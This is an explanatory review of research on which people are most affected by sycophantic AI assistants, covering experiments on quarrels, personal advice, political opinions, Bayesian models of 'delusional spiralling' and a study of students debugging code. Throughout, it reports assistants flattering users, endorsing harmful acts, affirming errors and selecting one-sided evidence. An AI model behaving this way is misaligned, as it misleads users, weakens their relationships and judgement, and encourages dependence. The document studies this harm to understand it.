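# Who Is Most Susceptible to Sycophantic AI: Expertise, AI Literacy, Loneliness and the Need for Validation

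## What it means to be susceptible to a flattering assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what users type. People ask assistants for facts, code and edits, and many also bring them quarrels, worries and decisions. Assistants often agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the situation warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its model because it was too sycophantic.

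The simplest cases concern facts. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and an assistant that replies that this is correct. This example is convenient for researchers because anyone can look up the capital, Canberra, and see that the assistant agreed with a false claim.

When people ask for advice about their own lives, there is often no answer to look up. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. Myra Cheng gives an example in KIOS's public radio report *AI's a suck up* (2026). Someone who found no bins in a park left their rubbish there and asked whether that was wrong. Members of an online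 forum said yes, because the city expects visitors to take their rubbish home. Some assistants said that leaving it on tree branches was perfectly reasonable.

Social sycophancy can take the form of disagreement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers that they didn't, it has contradicted the user and still given the comfort they hoped for. For this reason *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy in language models, defines it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the positive self-image that a person tries to keep up in company.

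Judging whether an assistant flatters "to excess" requires a standard. Cheng and colleagues compared assistants' replies with the verdicts of forum users and the advice of newspaper columnists, and they concede that these human answers probably reflect American norms. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, instead asked people to read conversations and rate the chatbot on a short questionnaire. These readers tended to see empathy in the same chatbots that they rated as sycophantic, so warmth and flattery are hard to distinguish in practice. Users seem to have the same difficulty in their own conversations, since Cheng and colleagues' participants described a flattering assistant as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did a critical one.

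Assistants flatter partly because of how companies train them. Once a model has learned from text, the company shows people pairs of answers, asks them which is better, and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they pick. People tend to pick answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues analysed roughly 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of selection by about 6%, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025). Unlike a courtier, who flatters to gain something, an assistant has no motive. Du and colleagues stress that its agreement results from its training data and the goals its designers set.

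### Four questions inside one

Being susceptible to a flattering assistant can mean four different things, and the person most susceptible in one sense may not be the most susceptible in another.

Exposure is how much sycophancy a person meets. Someone who talks over their marriage with an assistant every night may meet far more of it than someone who asks for a recipe twice a month. The amount also depends on how the assistant replies to that particular person. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found differences by model, language, topic and the user's demographic characteristics. The user's phrasing may matter too. *SyPS* (2026) measures how far a model's affirmation changes when the user presents the same situation with different social cues. Warmth of tone and memory of earlier conversations may also affect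 how much sycophancy a person meets.

In the strict sense, susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour change in response to a given amount of sycophancy. The same flattering reply may make one person more certain of being right while another is unaffected.

Choice concerns who seeks out flattery or comes back for more. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had talked to a flattering assistant rated themselves 13% more likely to use their assistant again for similar questions than participants who had talked to a critical one. Over time, this preference leads to more exposure to flattery. But it differs from susceptibility, because a person can enjoy compliments without believing them, and someone who never seeks praise can still be easily swayed. A preference can also differ from what people want on reflection. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction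 feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) documents a gap between what people say they want from AI, as opposed to friends and family, and what sycophantic AI gives them.

People differ in how much they stand to lose when an assistant wrongly affirms them. Du and colleagues imagine a user who plans to put all of their retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency because its price doubled last month. Telling this user "That's a great idea" could do lasting damage. The same reply would do almost no damage to someone who plans to risk the price of a lunch, even if both users believed it equally.

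These questions are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Du and colleagues propose a model of what makes sycophantic replies more likely, and they include gender as a user trait on the grounds that women often evaluate flattering feedback more positively than men. That finding is about how people respond to flattery and doesn't show whether assistants flatter women more.

Public health researchers draw similar distinctions. Finn Diderichsen's framework for explaining health inequalities between social groups separates differential exposure to a hazard, differential susceptibility to it and differential consequences. *School-related mediators in social inequalities in smoking* applies the framework to teenage smokers. A group may have more smokers, its members may be harmed more by each cigarette because of other hazards in their lives, or illness may have worse consequences for them. *Conceptualizing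 the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* warns that a researcher who examines exposure or susceptibility alone will only partly explain unequal harm. Diderichsen's framework does not treat choice separately, but a framework for assistants should, because users' preferences also feed back into training and so affect the responses other users get.

### How an experiment isolates susceptibility

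If a survey finds that people who talk to assistants every day have more inflated opinions of themselves than people who seldom do, the assistants may be the cause. But people with inflated opinions may also be more drawn to assistants, or some third factor may produce both. A randomised experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers decide by chance who gets which assistant. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so any difference that appears afterwards was very probably caused by the assistant.

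In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been, and those with the affirming version rated themselves about one point higher. Because the comparison was with a disapproving assistant, the difference would probably be smaller against a neutral one.

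Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people's ratings differ anyway. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two group averages by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation) and call the result an effect size, written *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

Cheng and colleagues' margin of error for the one-point difference implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points, assuming groups of about 400. That gives an effect size of about 0.6, where by convention about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The affirmed participants were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. The standard deviation there was about 1.9, which gives an effect size a little under 0.3.

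An average like this can hide differences between participants. Researchers would see a one-point shift if everyone moved one point, but also if half the participants moved two points and the rest did not move. To distinguish these cases, they look for a moderator, a trait or circumstance that makes the effect larger or smaller. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus statement on medical trials, follows Kraemer and colleagues in defining a moderator as a characteristic, measured before treatment, that interacts with the treatment to change the outcome. A characteristic that is associated with better or worse outcomes but does not interact with the treatment is only a predictor.

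The two are easily confused in the case of loneliness. In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, people use either a plain or a flattering assistant for a month and then score their well-being out of 100.

| | Plain assistant | Flattering assistant | Loss due to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lonely | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Lonely | 50 | 45 | 5 |

In this table, loneliness predicts lower well-being but does not moderate the effect of flattery. Lonely people scored 20 points lower than others with either assistant, and flattery lowered everyone's score by 5 points. Lonely people who used the flattering assistant therefore had the lowest scores, although flattery affected them no more than anyone else. If the bottom middle figure were 35 instead of 45, flattery would have lowered lonely people's scores by 15 points and other people's by 5, and loneliness would be a moderator.

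The same distinction can be put as an equation, which is roughly how researchers test it. Let *F* be 1 for people with the flattering assistant and 0 for the rest, and let *L* be 1 for lonely people and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{well-being} = 70 - 5F - 20L + m(F \times L)$$

The term with *m* applies only to people who are both lonely and flattered. In the table *m* is zero, and in the altered version it is −10. The claim that lonely people are more susceptible is a claim about *m*, so even strong evidence about the 20 does not bear on it.

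A researcher who studied only the right-hand group, the people with the flattering assistant, would see the 20-point gap but could not tell the two situations apart. *Personalised psychotherapy in primary care*, which compares two treatments for depression, makes the general point that only a test of the interaction can show whether a characteristic changes the difference between treatments. It also notes that such tests need more statistical power, which usually means more participants.

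Agreeableness, a standard personality trait, was a predictor of this harmless kind in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People who scored higher on it differed from others in their willingness to repair the relationship, but the researchers found no reliable sign that agreeableness changed how much sycophancy reduced that willingness.

### Equal susceptibility and unequal harm

An experiment isolates susceptibility by holding the other three factors constant. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, everyone had eight rounds with a randomly assigned assistant, so exposure hardly varied and nobody chose their assistant. The researchers also steered participants towards relatively low-stakes conflicts to spare them distress, which limited the harm a mistaken belief could do. These decisions suit the purpose, but they mean that a finding of equal shifts would not show whether people are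 harmed equally outside the laboratory.

Equally susceptible people can be harmed to different degrees. In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben have each fallen out with a friend, and each was mostly to blame. Both discuss the quarrel with an assistant that takes their side. Each conversation makes either of them half a point more certain, on a 100-point scale, that the friend was at fault, so they are equally susceptible. But Ana has two such conversations a week and Ben has fourteen. Ana also has plenty of other friends, and this one will probably call her anyway. Ben's friend is the only person who visits him, so each point of false certainty does him three times as much harm.

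| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Shift per flattering conversation | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Flattering conversations per week | 2 | 14 |
| Shift after four weeks | 4 points | 28 points |
| Cost of each point of shift | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Total cost | 4 units | 84 units |

Ben's total harm is 21 times Ana's because he has seven times the exposure and each exposure does him three times the harm. A randomised experiment that gave each of them one conversation would have shown no difference between them.

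The multiplication assumes that every conversation adds as much as the one before. Real shifts may level off or fade between conversations, and only studies that follow the same people for weeks can show how they add up. But the conclusion would hold even if the shifts levelled off considerably. If Ben's certainty stopped rising after 10 points, his total would be 30 units, still more than seven times Ana's.

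Greater susceptibility also doesn't always lead to greater harm. A third user, Carla, is twice as susceptible as Ana, so each conversation moves her a full point, but she has only one conversation a week and a circle of friends as wide as Ana's. After four weeks she has shifted 4 points and suffered 4 units of harm, the same as Ana. Ben is worse off than Carla, even though she is the most susceptible of the three.

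### The answers on offer

Cheng and colleagues hold that sycophancy can sway anyone, not only vulnerable or technologically naive people. Another view is that it misleads people most on subjects they know little about, because they cannot check what the assistant tells them. Some researchers expect people who lack AI literacy, the knowledge of how these systems work and fail, to mistake agreement for an independent opinion. Others think that lonely people and heavy users are affected most. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, describes emotional reliance among some heavy users as a risk that researchers have observed. People with a lasting need for approval are another candidate group, because an assistant's praise may matter more to them than to anyone else.

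## The case that almost everyone is affected about equally

Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophantic AI affects people in general. Press reports of users who became deluded or suicidal after long conversations with assistants had made it look like a danger to a vulnerable few. In the 2025 version of their paper, they concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible. In the longer version, which *Science* published in March 2026 with an additional experiment, they wrote "almost anyone".

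Part of their argument concerns the assistants. Between March and August 2025 they tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose authors the community had blamed. The models sided with the author in 51% of them. The third test used statements about lying, forging a signature and other harmful acts, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position. So people can encounter flattery without looking for it.

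Most people like to think of themselves as generous, honourable and decent, so they welcome a reply that confirms this, whatever their age or personality. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues recorded, the flattering assistant raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical assistant did. Someone who hears nothing about the other side of a quarrel has less reason to apologise, even if they aren't unusually susceptible to flattery.

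### Three experiments on quarrels

The *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, all living in the United States. In two of them, participants read about a stranger's quarrel and imagined that it was their own. Cheng and colleagues chose four of the forum's dilemmas in which the community had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one dilemma, someone whose wife is six weeks pregnant tells the family at Christmas, and a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Some participants then read a reply that excused the announcement as a natural wish to share good news, and others read one that called it poorly thought out. Everyone then wrote a message to the offended person and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

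Each of these two experiments also varied something else. In the style experiment (804 people), half the replies were neutral in tone and half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". In the source experiment (801 people), the researchers told half the participants that a human had written the reply, although AI had written every reply.

In the live experiment described earlier, 800 people discussed their own conflicts with an AI assistant over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and turned away 881 who had never had a quarrel very similar to any of four examples, such as leaving someone out of a party. To check that the flattering assistant was realistic, they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering assistant's than to the critical one's.

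| Experiment | Rise in feeling "in the right" (95% confidence interval) | Fall in willingness to repair (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Style, imagined quarrel | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Source, imagined quarrel | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.36) |
| Live, own quarrel | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.75) |

The figures compare people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one, in points on the seven-point scale. When writing to the other person, about 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

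Flattery had about half as much effect on people in their own quarrels as in imagined ones. One likely reason is that people already have a view of their own conflicts, whereas participants in the other two experiments had learned of the quarrel only a minute before the reply. In the live experiment, the kind of quarrel made a larger difference than flattery did. People who had left somebody out were about 0.7 points more willing to make amends than people who had meddled in someone else's affairs.

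Neither a friendly tone nor who people thought had written the reply reliably changed how much flattery shifted their judgements. Participants who thought a human had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, and their moral trust in its author 1.09 points higher, than those who thought an AI had. But flattery swayed both groups about equally. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that general scepticism about AI gives little protection against flattery.

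### The search for people who moved further

Cheng and colleagues used participants' traits in two ways, but only the second bears on who is most susceptible. They first added the traits to their equations as controls, and the effect of flattery hardly changed. In the live experiment, it went from 1.03 to 1.08 points for feeling right and from 0.49 to 0.53 for willingness to repair. This shows that the effect didn't arise because, say, the flattered group happened to contain more people with a high opinion of themselves, but it doesn't show that flattery affected everyone equally.

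For that, they tested each trait as a moderator, including age, gender, ethnicity and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which they measured with a ten-question survey. They also tested attitudes to AI, how often people used AI and how many AI systems they had used. As a rough proxy for knowledge of AI, they counted the systems each participant had heard of.

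With so many tests, some will look positive by luck. Researchers usually treat a result as notable when its *p*-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the trait made no difference. Judging by the published figures, there were about 22 tests for each of six outcomes in the style experiment and about 21 for each in the live one. Luck alone should produce six or seven results below 0.05 per experiment. The researchers found eight in the style experiment and four in the live one. They corrected for the number of tests with a standard method that converts each *p*-value into a stricter figure, *q*.

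These are all the results below 0.05 that concern feeling right or willingness to repair:

| Experiment | Outcome | Trait | Change in flattery's effect | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Feeling right | Positive attitude to AI | +0.31 per point | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Style | Willingness to repair | Non-binary gender | −2.64 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| Style | Willingness to repair | Positive attitude to AI | −0.21 per point | 0.005 | 0.051 |
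| Style | Willingness to repair | AI use | +0.29 per unit | 0.022 | 0.16 |
| Live | Willingness to repair | Positive attitude to AI | −0.20 per point | 0.015 | 0.31 |

Most of the table supports the view that people are affected alike. The very large figure for non-binary participants comes from only ten people. Flattery reduced willingness to repair less among heavier AI users than among lighter ones, the opposite of what a worried observer might expect. Age, ethnicity, the five personality traits and the number of AI systems people had heard of do not appear in the table. A few personality results had p-values below 0.05 for trust, the rated quality of replies and the wish to return, but none survived correction. Two of them suggested that flattery won over agreeable people less than others.

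Attitudes to AI are the exception. In the style experiment, flattery raised the sense of being right by about two points on average, plus 0.31 for each point a participant scored above average in enthusiasm for AI. The increase would have been about 2.7 points for a participant two points above average and about 1.4 for one two points below. Cheng and colleagues did not replicate this pattern in the live experiment (*p* = 0.08, *q* = 0.83), and they conclude that there is no reliable evidence that it holds when people have a personal stake.

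That conclusion seems a little too quick for willingness to repair. The two experiments used different people and produced almost the same estimates, −0.21 and −0.20. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate is −0.20, with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.05, and would comfortably survive the correction. The difference would be considerable in the live experiment, where flattery would reduce willingness to make amends by about 0.9 points for someone two points keener on AI than average, but by only about 0.1 points for someone two points cooler. However, pooling results after seeing that they agree makes them look stronger than they are. The *Science* paper also mentions the attitude effect only for the style experiment, so including the source experiment might weaken the estimate. Finally, participants answered the attitude questions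 after the assistant had praised or criticised them, which may have affected their answers.

The other exception comes from the source experiment, where Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Each step up in perceived objectivity added 0.72 to flattery's effect on feeling right and 0.52 to the drop in willingness to repair. But it is hard to read this as a finding about a type of person, because participants were judging the author of a reply. Someone the reply has already convinced is likely to call its author objective, so persuasion could as easily have caused the perceived objectivity as resulted from it.

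Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. None of the three experiments could therefore measure how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from disapproval.

### Three weeks of personal advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants. To build a neutral assistant, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply without telling it whose side to take, then asked it to remove any remaining praise or agreement. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who worked on the *Science* paper, also co-wrote this one, so it is not a wholly independent test.

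The largest of the five was a three-week trial with 1,364 people, chosen to match the United States population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that looked for flaws in their reasoning, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each. The topics were personal and usually involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could be harmful.

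At the end, people with the flattering assistant were more inclined to treat it as an alternative to friends and family for advice than people with the neutral one. For them, the gap between the two sources was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70, *d* = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people as before. An effect size of 0.2 means that about 58% of the flattered group would score beyond the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

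Flattery had a detectable effect on only one of the four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance, the preference between AI and human advice. It had none on how well people felt other humans understood them, on intellectual humility or on whether they rated themselves above the average person. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure.

Before the trial, the researchers had also chosen the traits that might make flattery more powerful. People with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice did not react more strongly on any of the four primary outcomes. Two of the shorter studies gave similar results. Among 391 people who rated the support they got from one conversation, frequent users of AI responded to flattery much as others did. In a study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering assistant expected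 to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18), and this effect did not depend on how close they were to that person.

These are better tests of who is vulnerable than those in the *Science* paper, because the researchers specified a few plausible traits beforehand instead of searching through about 20. The null results are informative even for outcomes with no average effect, since an average can hide harm that falls only on isolated people. But the trial's tests covered only the primary outcomes, so the published moderator results don't show whether people with few friends lost more satisfaction with their social lives than people with many. Effects of this size also make differences between groups hard to detect.

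Ibrahim and colleagues describe their results as lasting effects "even on the median user". This claim is slightly stronger than an average can support, because most of the shift could still come from a few people whom none of the chosen traits identifies.

Comparisons with a neutral assistant also cast some doubt on how large the effects in the *Science* paper are. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further study on conflicts, with 1,099 people, and found that one conversation with a flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or try less to see their side, than one with a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues had asked how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, it is quite possible that much of the gap in the quarrel experiments came from the critical assistant making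 people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

### Who chooses the flattering assistant

In the last of the five studies, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

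People who picked the flattering assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. So people seem to have chosen the flattering assistant more for how the conversation felt than for the advice. This fits the three-week trial, where feeling understood accounted statistically for more than half of the shift towards AI advice and greater certainty accounted for none of it.

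Forty-five percent of the participants wanted one of the other assistants. People evidently differ in their taste for flattery, even when researchers find no differences in how much it influences them. If those participants could act on their preference, their exposure to flattery would fall, while that of most of the others would stay the same.

### Political opinions and self-image

Quarrels and personal dilemmas have no correct answer, and people may be unusually ready to accept a sympathetic verdict on them. Political opinions are a harder test of flattery's influence because people often hold them firmly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Ibrahim and colleagues were still citing it as a preprint, not yet reviewed by a journal, in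 May 2026.

Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

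The researchers then separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided selection of facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation, or praise, drove people's enjoyment. If this is right, a person who dislikes compliments would not be much safer than one who loves them.

The effect on self-image is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no difference (*d* = 0.06) when they asked people, after three weeks, to compare themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues asked about self-image in connection with a brief conversation, so the findings could differ because the boost fades or because the topics were different. The main results of the political experiments also do not settle who is most susceptible. They are averages for whole samples, and the summary of the work mentions no trait that strengthened or weakened them.

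### How a perfectly rational user goes wrong

Experiments can only test the people who take part in them. Some researchers have instead asked whether anyone could be immune in principle, and they begin with a reasoner who has no wish for approval and makes no errors of logic. Such a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which prescribes how much a belief should change when new evidence arrives:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the belief is true}}{\text{chance of this evidence if the belief is false}}$$

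An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Lena wonders whether a herbal supplement relieves migraines. It doesn't, but she thinks it as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. If the supplement worked, 80% of the people who tried it would report feeling better. If it didn't, 50% would, because migraines often pass by themselves. Each favourable report should therefore multiply her odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each unfavourable report by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

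Lena tells an assistant she has a hunch the supplement works and asks for ten reports from people who have tried it. Her conclusion depends on how the assistant picks the reports.

| How the assistant picks reports | Favourable | Unfavourable | Lena's odds afterwards | Her belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all reports | 5 | 5 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| In the proportion expected if she were right | 8 | 2 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
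| Only favourable ones | 10 | 0 | 110 to 1 | 99% |

Lena's mistake is treating a selected sample as a fair one. Her arithmetic is correct in every row, and the reports could all be genuine.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out the middle row in general terms. In their model, a person forms a hypothesis *h\** from some initial information and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the world as it is, while a flattering one draws it from the world as it would be if *h\** were true. The person treats the example as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. With an unbiased chatbot, repeated examples lead the person to the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses they are considering. With a flattering chatbot, they become more and more certain of *h\**, whatever it is.

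Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population of such people makes no progress. Suppose that Omar is as undecided as Lena but tells the assistant he suspects the supplement is useless, so he gets favourable reports only half the time. After one report, Lena's belief will on average have risen from 50% to 55%, and Omar's will have fallen to 45%. The average of the two is still 50%. An unbiased assistant would have brought both down to 45%, which is nearer the truth. The general result is

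$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here *d₀* is what people knew at the start, *d₁* is the example from the chatbot, and the left-hand side is people's belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing the example, averaged over all the hunches they might bring and all the examples they might get. This average equals the belief they started with because the flattering chatbot generates its examples from the same mixture of hypotheses that people already held, so the examples contain no new information. Omar ends up closer to the truth than Lena only because he happened to start with the right hunch.

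Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people behave this way by adapting a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that obeyed the true rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

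| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | not reported |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Followed no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and they became more confident. Batista and Griffiths found no reliable difference between the ordinary chatbot and one told to confirm people's guesses. The gap between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. Missing ratings also weaken the comparison of confidence, since 16% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, against 2% of those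 who saw confirming ones. The puzzle was abstract, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths recorded participants' age, gender, education and use of AI, but did not report testing whether any of these changed the result.

This work and the political experiments agree on one point: selected evidence moves beliefs even where there is little or no praise.

### What the models assume about the user

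Batista and Griffiths assume that the user doesn't know the examples are selected. This matters a great deal, because if Lena knew that the assistant would show her eight favourable reports and two unfavourable ones whether or not the supplement worked, the reports would be equally likely either way. She would multiply her odds by 1, and her estimate would stay at 50%.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a simple model of a rational user. In the simulations, a sycophantic chatbot could cause even an ideal reasoner to undergo "delusional spiralling", which means growing dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long conversation. Neither stopping the chatbot from making false claims nor informing users that it might be sycophantic prevented this.

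The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* gives much the same explanation for the first remedy's failure as the bottom row of Lena's table. A chatbot that states only true facts can still choose the ones that suit the user. For the second remedy, the article uses the researchers' comparison with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that the prosecutor presents only evidence that helps the case, but that evidence is still informative, so the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate anyway.

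Lena's example shows why a warning helps only partly. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be picking reports at random or flattering her by picking them in the proportion she would expect if she were right. After eight favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, her confidence in the supplement will be 64% instead of 87%, and more reports in the same proportion would never raise it above two-thirds. If she puts the chance of flattery at only 10%, the ten reports raise her confidence to 81%, and further ones could raise it to 91%. Her protection depends on how strongly she suspects the assistant, and a general notice that chatbots sometimes flatter might not make her much more suspicious.

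UNU goes too far in calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed". According to a headline in PPC Land, an online trade publication, chatbots that were always sycophantic deluded half of the simulated users. The other half escaped, although all of them reasoned by the same ideal rule. Among real people, too, the initial hunch and the order of the evidence could determine who spirals, even if they had the same character. A study of only the people who spiraled might therefore lead researchers to look for a shared weakness that doesn't exist.

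The ideal user in these models doesn't enjoy praise, fear rejection or lack company, so the models provide no evidence on whether lonely or insecure people are affected more than others. They do show that good reasoning is not enough to make a person immune.

They do not imply that everyone ends up equally misled, either. A pharmacist might start out 95% sure that the supplement is useless, trust the assistant as fully as Lena first did, and read the same eight favourable and two unfavourable reports. The reports would multiply the pharmacist's odds that the supplement works by 6.9, as they did Lena's. But the pharmacist would finish at 27% and still think it probably doesn't work, while Lena finishes at 87% and may well buy it.

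## The case that people who know little about a subject are misled most

Some researchers think the pharmacist's advantage over Lena is typical, and that flattery misleads people who know little about a subject more than it misleads experts.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) describes a cycle that would mislead people who know little about a subject. Suppose a student wants to improve a program that predicts who earns a high income. She believes it does badly because some columns of data contain much larger numbers than others, but this makes no difference to the kind of program she is using. She asks an assistant whether to rescale the columns, so her question contains her mistake. A flattering assistant calls this a sensible idea and writes the code. The code runs and the predictions are no better, but she can't tell whether the idea was wrong or she carried it out badly. She asks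 for more help with rescaling, and the cycle repeats.

An expert would probably not have held the false belief in the first place, and would be more likely to recognise that a reply agreeing with it is wrong. An assistant that gives way to users can even help an expert, since it will accept a tax lawyer's correction of a real error in a draft. But it will also give way when a novice objects to a correct sentence, which makes the draft worse.

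Assistants often affirm users' mistakes. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), language models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and about as often with self-described beginners as with advanced users. It is harder to show that this agreement harms novices more because they know less.

### Twenty-four students and two chatbots

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates learning machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs find patterns in data. The students averaged about three correct answers out of five basic questions, so they knew the main ideas but were far from fluent.

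Each student tried to fix two short programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a flattering chatbot for one program and a more candid one for the other.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate step gave them a list of the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The flattering chatbot was told to affirm the student's beliefs and never contradict them. The candid chatbot did not get this instruction, and it tended to correct the mistakes. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots were similarly accurate.

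The researchers scored each repaired program by how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{F_{\text{student}} - F_{\text{original}}}{F_{\text{repaired}} - F_{\text{original}}}$$

*F* is the F1 score, which is high when a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. A student's score was 0% if the program's performance was unchanged and 100% if it matched the researchers' repaired version. Students averaged 49% with the candid chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, and the 5% was not reliably different from no improvement.

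The results varied widely between students. If the gaps between each student's two scores followed a bell curve, the published test implies that about a quarter of the students did at least as well with flattery as without it. Some of that variation will have come from the two programs and from chance.

Students also rated 12 statements about each program, such as "The training dataset has outliers", from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The candid chatbot moved students' wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the flattering one left them roughly unchanged. Neither reliably affected beliefs that were already correct. So the flattering chatbot seems to have harmed students mainly by leaving their existing errors in place, and there is little sign that it introduced new ones.

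Bo and colleagues then coded what the students did at each step. Students put misconceptions into their questions about as often with either chatbot and relied on its advice to a similar extent. But with the flattering chatbot they spent about 47% of their time acting on wrong or irrelevant suggestions, compared with 3% with the candid one. One student asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

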